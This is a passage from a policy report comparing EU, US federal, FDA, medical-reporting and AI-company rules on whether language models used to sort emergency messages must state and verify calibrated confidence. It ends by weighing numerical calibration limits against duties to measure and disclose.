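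The Act's strictest oversight applies to remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. With some exceptions for police and border work, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The Act requires nothing similar for emergency calls, where it would hardly be practical. If two people each read 1,000 messages, at a minute per message, they would spend more than 33 hours in total.

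The EU has also postponed these rules. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) applies them to emergency-call systems from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, an unofficial copy of the text, shows the new dates.) Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A city that installed a call-sorting system in 2025 could therefore use it for five years before it had to comply.

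One stated reason for the delay is that the technical standards were late. The same regulation also weakened the duty to train staff. Organisations that provide or use AI previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy, but now need only take measures to support its development. This could affect how staff interpret confidence figures, since an untrained officer may not know whether "90%" describes the answer, the source or the whole batch.

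### US federal rules

Two memoranda from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) govern AI in US federal agencies, but they do not bind city or county emergency offices. One of them, M-25-21 from April 2025, covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. According to Mondaq, this category is presumed to include patient diagnosis and treatment. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) traces the rules of both the Biden and Trump administrations to a decade of advocacy by civil society, industry and academics, so the basic approach has survived a change of administration.

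Before an agency uses high-impact AI, it must test the system in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. If it has no access to the model, it can send queries and observe the outputs, or give the vendor test data and obtain the results. Either method could measure calibration if the outputs included a confidence figure. The agency must also complete an impact assessment. Someone who did not work on the system must review the assessment, and an official must sign to accept the risk. Monitoring afterwards must be able to detect changes in the system or in the context of use, and a new kind of disaster should count as a change in context. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* also lists human oversight among the required practices. The agency must safely discontinue any use that does not comply.

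Pilots of limited scale and duration are exempt from the practices. An agency's chief AI officer can also waive a requirement that would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", as an agency might argue during a hurricane. The officer needs a written risk assessment and must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days. The practices are optional for the intelligence agencies, but an analyst there who puts an LLM's text into a report must still follow ICD 203, which covers every analytic product.

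The second memorandum, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (M-26-04, 2025), comes closer to a rule on confidence. It requires LLMs that agencies buy to "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". The Department of Energy's *Acquisition Letter AL 2026-05* (2026) addresses the memorandum for the department's contracting officers.

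This wording covers doubt about the information but not about the model. A message from a family on a roof can be clear, and the model may still send it to the road crew. The wording requires no acknowledgement in that case, because the information is neither incomplete nor contradictory. A developer could also satisfy the wording by adding "some information may be incomplete" to every answer. Like marking every message "90%", this would not help users tell which answers are more likely to be wrong.

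An article in Lawfare objects that OMB does not make clear how an LLM should determine whether an analysis is accurate, and adds that LLMs have no mechanism for determining factuality. The second claim is too strong, because agreement among repeated answers and the model's internal activations both contain information about whether an answer is right. Still, OMB's memorandum would be easier to enforce if it tied uncertainty to a measurement. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that vendors must provide user guides, a way for users to give feedback, and evaluation scores for accuracy and bias, but it does not list calibration. The guidance will expire after two years unless OMB extends it.

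The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. Organisations that follow it document the limits of a system's knowledge, plan how people will oversee its output, and measure performance under conditions similar to actual use. In its 2024 profile for generative AI, NIST treats confidently stated false content as a separate risk and notes that people may believe it because it sounds confident. The profile describes the problem more directly than any of the binding rules, but sets no limit on calibration error.

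In medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates some decision-support software as a medical device. Software for doctors can avoid this regulation if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendations and so need not rely primarily on them. The FDA's 2022 guidance gave developers a reason not to state probabilities, because software that gave a risk score or probability for a specific disease generally counted as a device. A developer that replaced "consider testing for diabetes" with the more precise "30% chance of diabetes" could have brought its product under regulation, even if the estimate was well calibrated.

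In January 2026, the FDA relaxed parts of its guidance, including its treatment of software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The exemption still depends more on whether the software explains its advice than on whether it states its confidence, an approach that suits only advice a doctor can check quickly.

### Guidance for emergency managers and researchers

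In newer advice for emergency managers, Greenberg and Anderson recommend that a person validate AI output before anyone acts on it. Keeping a human in the loop is one of the principles they drew from their workshops. They also advise agencies to run a pilot before full adoption, and suggest asking whether a product has performed well in the real world or only in simulations, and whether the vendor is open about its shortcomings.

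A vendor could answer all of these sensible questions well without knowing whether its confidence figures are accurate. Validating every output before acting is feasible for an evacuation plan but not for 1,000 messages in an hour. On a busy night, an agency that adopted the principle would have to ignore it, stop using the model or decide which messages to validate, and the guidance does not explain how to decide.

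Forthcoming guidance could easily fill this gap. Aspen Digital's *AI for Disasters + Emergencies* (2026) announces a playbook for choosing and evaluating tools, an education programme that will cover how to review AI output, and pilots with participating agencies. The playbook could include a page on comparing stated confidence with results, and the pilots could provide the first published figures of this kind from working emergency offices. Greenberg and Anderson mention exercises and shadow testing as low-risk ways to try new tools, and either would produce the data needed for this comparison.

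There is less guidance on how to display uncertainty. In *Yes, No, Maybe So*, a report from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, Dreslin and Baweja (2025) describe a plan to interview analysts in a high-stakes field while showing them model outputs with different kinds of uncertainty information. They write that it is still unclear how analysts engage with this information and how it affects their reliance on a system. The report's abstract gives no results, so it supports more research but not any particular display.

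Medical research has the clearest precedent for routine reporting of calibration. TRIPOD, a checklist for papers on clinical prediction models, has included calibration alongside discrimination since 2015. The 2024 version for AI, TRIPOD+AI, also covers performance in important subgroups and any recalibration. It sets no minimum standard for calibration, so a paper about a badly calibrated model can comply fully by reporting how bad the calibration is. A hospital can then decide whether the model suits its purpose. TRIPOD-LLM, from 2025, adapts the checklist to language models, whose free-text answers often come with no probability to check. Journals can refuse papers that ignore these checklists, but no one has similar power over a company selling software to a flood centre.

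### What developers promise

Anthropic trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution. The January 2026 version treats calibration as part of honesty. Under it, Claude should acknowledge uncertainty or ignorance when relevant, and should not convey more or less confidence than it has. Unlike OMB's wording, this guidance covers doubt about the model's own knowledge.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The 2025 versions directed models to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does, especially when the stakes are high. They also ranked outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. OpenAI has since revised the document. The order is reasonable for emergency work, but a ranking can't determine when a model should decline to answer. That depends on how much worse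 a wrong answer is than no answer, and the difference is far greater for the address of a rescue than for a press release.

Both documents describe how a model should behave, but neither sets a measurable target for calibration. The companies' recent reports contain no calibration figures, so a buyer can't tell from them how far the models meet these aims. The aims also concern what a model writes in conversation, and a model can't hedge if an agency's software forces it to reply with a single queue name.

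Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 requires a qualified professional to review output in fields such as law and health care before it is final, and requires that users be told AI was involved. These requirements apply to consumer products, not to dealings between businesses. OpenAI's usage policy of October 2025 prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review in listed sensitive areas, including medicine and essential government services. Neither policy defines review, so an officer who glances at a queue of 1,000 messages and presses "approve" might claim to have reviewed them.

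### The requirements compared

| Document | Status | Confidence shown | Calibration checked | Tested locally | Explained to users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICD 203 (ODNI) | Binding on US intelligence agencies | Yes, in fixed terms | No | No | Yes, with reasons for doubt |
| IPCC guidance note | Guidance for authors | Yes, in fixed terms | No | No | Yes |
| WMO guidelines and verification scheme | Guidance and shared practice | Yes | Yes | Encouraged | Yes |
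| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Law, from December 2027 for emergency calls | No | No, only accuracy | No | Yes |
| NIST framework and profile | Voluntary | No | No set measure | Yes, in similar conditions | Yes, including limits |
| M-25-21 (OMB) | Binding on federal agencies | No | No | Yes | Through staff training |
| M-26-04 (OMB) | Binding on federal purchases | Only for gaps or conflicts in information | No | No | Through user guides |
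| FDA guidance | Interpretation of device law | No | No | No | Yes, the basis for advice |
| Greenberg and Anderson | Advice | No | No | Yes, in pilots | Through training |
| Dreslin and Baweja | Research plan | Under study | No | No | Under study |
| TRIPOD+AI | Reporting checklist | No | Yes, in published studies | No | No |
| Anthropic's constitution | Company policy | Yes, when relevant | No set measure | No | No |
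| OpenAI's Model Spec (2025) | Company policy | Yes, when it should affect the user | No set measure | No | No |
| Both companies' usage policies | Terms of use | No | No | No | No, but some uses need human review |

None of the binding rules requires anyone to check an LLM's calibration. The practices that include such checks come from weather forecasting and medical statistics, where people already compared probabilities with outcomes before LLMs existed.

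### Oversight without a signal

Critics of the AI Act argue that requiring human oversight achieves little if the person doesn't know which outputs to check. A duty officer may understand the system's limits, know about automation bias and be able to override any assignment, as Article 14 requires. But an officer who checks a random fifth of the messages will still miss most of the errors. With a good confidence signal, the same officer could catch most of them in the same time. Article 14 does not clearly distinguish between a system with such a signal and one without.

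The duty to remain aware of automation bias looks especially weak, because an officer can be fully aware of the bias and still have no way to tell which assignments are wrong. In *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, an expert warns that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea".

Oversight still does some good without a signal. An officer can shut down a system that has started sending every message to one queue, and a named official has to answer for the result. A signal is also not enough by itself, because an overseer needs time and a reason to act on it. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians often failed to act fully on sound red alerts.

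*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a related choice for regulators between checklists and experiments. Checklists take few resources but may miss whether oversight works, while experiments give better evidence but take more resources and depend on the setting. For example, a checklist can confirm that a stop button exists. A flood centre could run a small experiment by adding 20 messages with known sorting errors to an exercise and counting how many its staff catch. If staff have time to read a fifth of the messages and catch four of the errors, they are doing no better than if they had picked messages to read at random.

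One response would be to set a numerical standard, such as a maximum expected calibration error (ECE) for any LLM used in dispatch, but opponents say this would be premature. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, identifies the Act's broad scope as a central challenge, because high-risk systems use many techniques for many purposes. This variety makes it hard to define "appropriate accuracy". An acceptable level of calibration would be even harder to define, since a five-point error can be harmless in one decision and disastrous in another.

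A single limit on ECE could also favour the wrong product. With a limit of 0.05, a system that marked every message "90%" and was right 90% of the time would pass with an ECE of zero, even though the officer would have to choose which messages to check at random. A system with 90 of its 100 errors among the 200 messages it rated least certain would fail if its stated confidence were eight points too high throughout, because its ECE would be 0.08. In small tests, chance could also decide the result. With a limit of 0.02 and a test of 100 messages, even the perfectly calibrated "90%" system would fail about 40% of the time.

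AUROC measures how well a system's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Requiring a minimum AUROC would reward this ability, called discrimination, but vendors could easily manipulate the score. Suppose a system has an AUROC of 0.70 on 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. The vendor then adds 900 obvious messages, such as advertisements, to the test, and the system sorts them all correctly with higher confidence than it has in any of its errors. Half the right answers now rank above every error, so the AUROC rises to 0.85, the average of 0.70 and 1, even though the system is no better at finding a misfiled rescue call.

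These are good arguments against a universal pass mark, but they don't apply to a duty to measure and disclose. TRIPOD has worked that way for more than a decade, and under the AI Act vendors must likewise declare accuracy but don't have to reach a fixed number. The EU could add calibration without changing the law. Article 15 already directs the Commission to encourage ways of measuring accuracy and "any other relevant performance metrics", and the Commission must also issue guidelines on applying these articles. OMB could add calibration to the scores vendors provide.

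Disclosure also has weaknesses. A vendor could choose flattering test cases, and a county with one emergency manager may not know how to read a reliability diagram. Such a county could instead set a limit on missed errors in its contract. For example, it might require that no more than ten serious errors remain per 1,000 messages after staff read the 200 least certain, as measured on saved messages from at least two past disasters. The county can set this limit now because it knows how much harm errors would cause and how many messages its staff can read.
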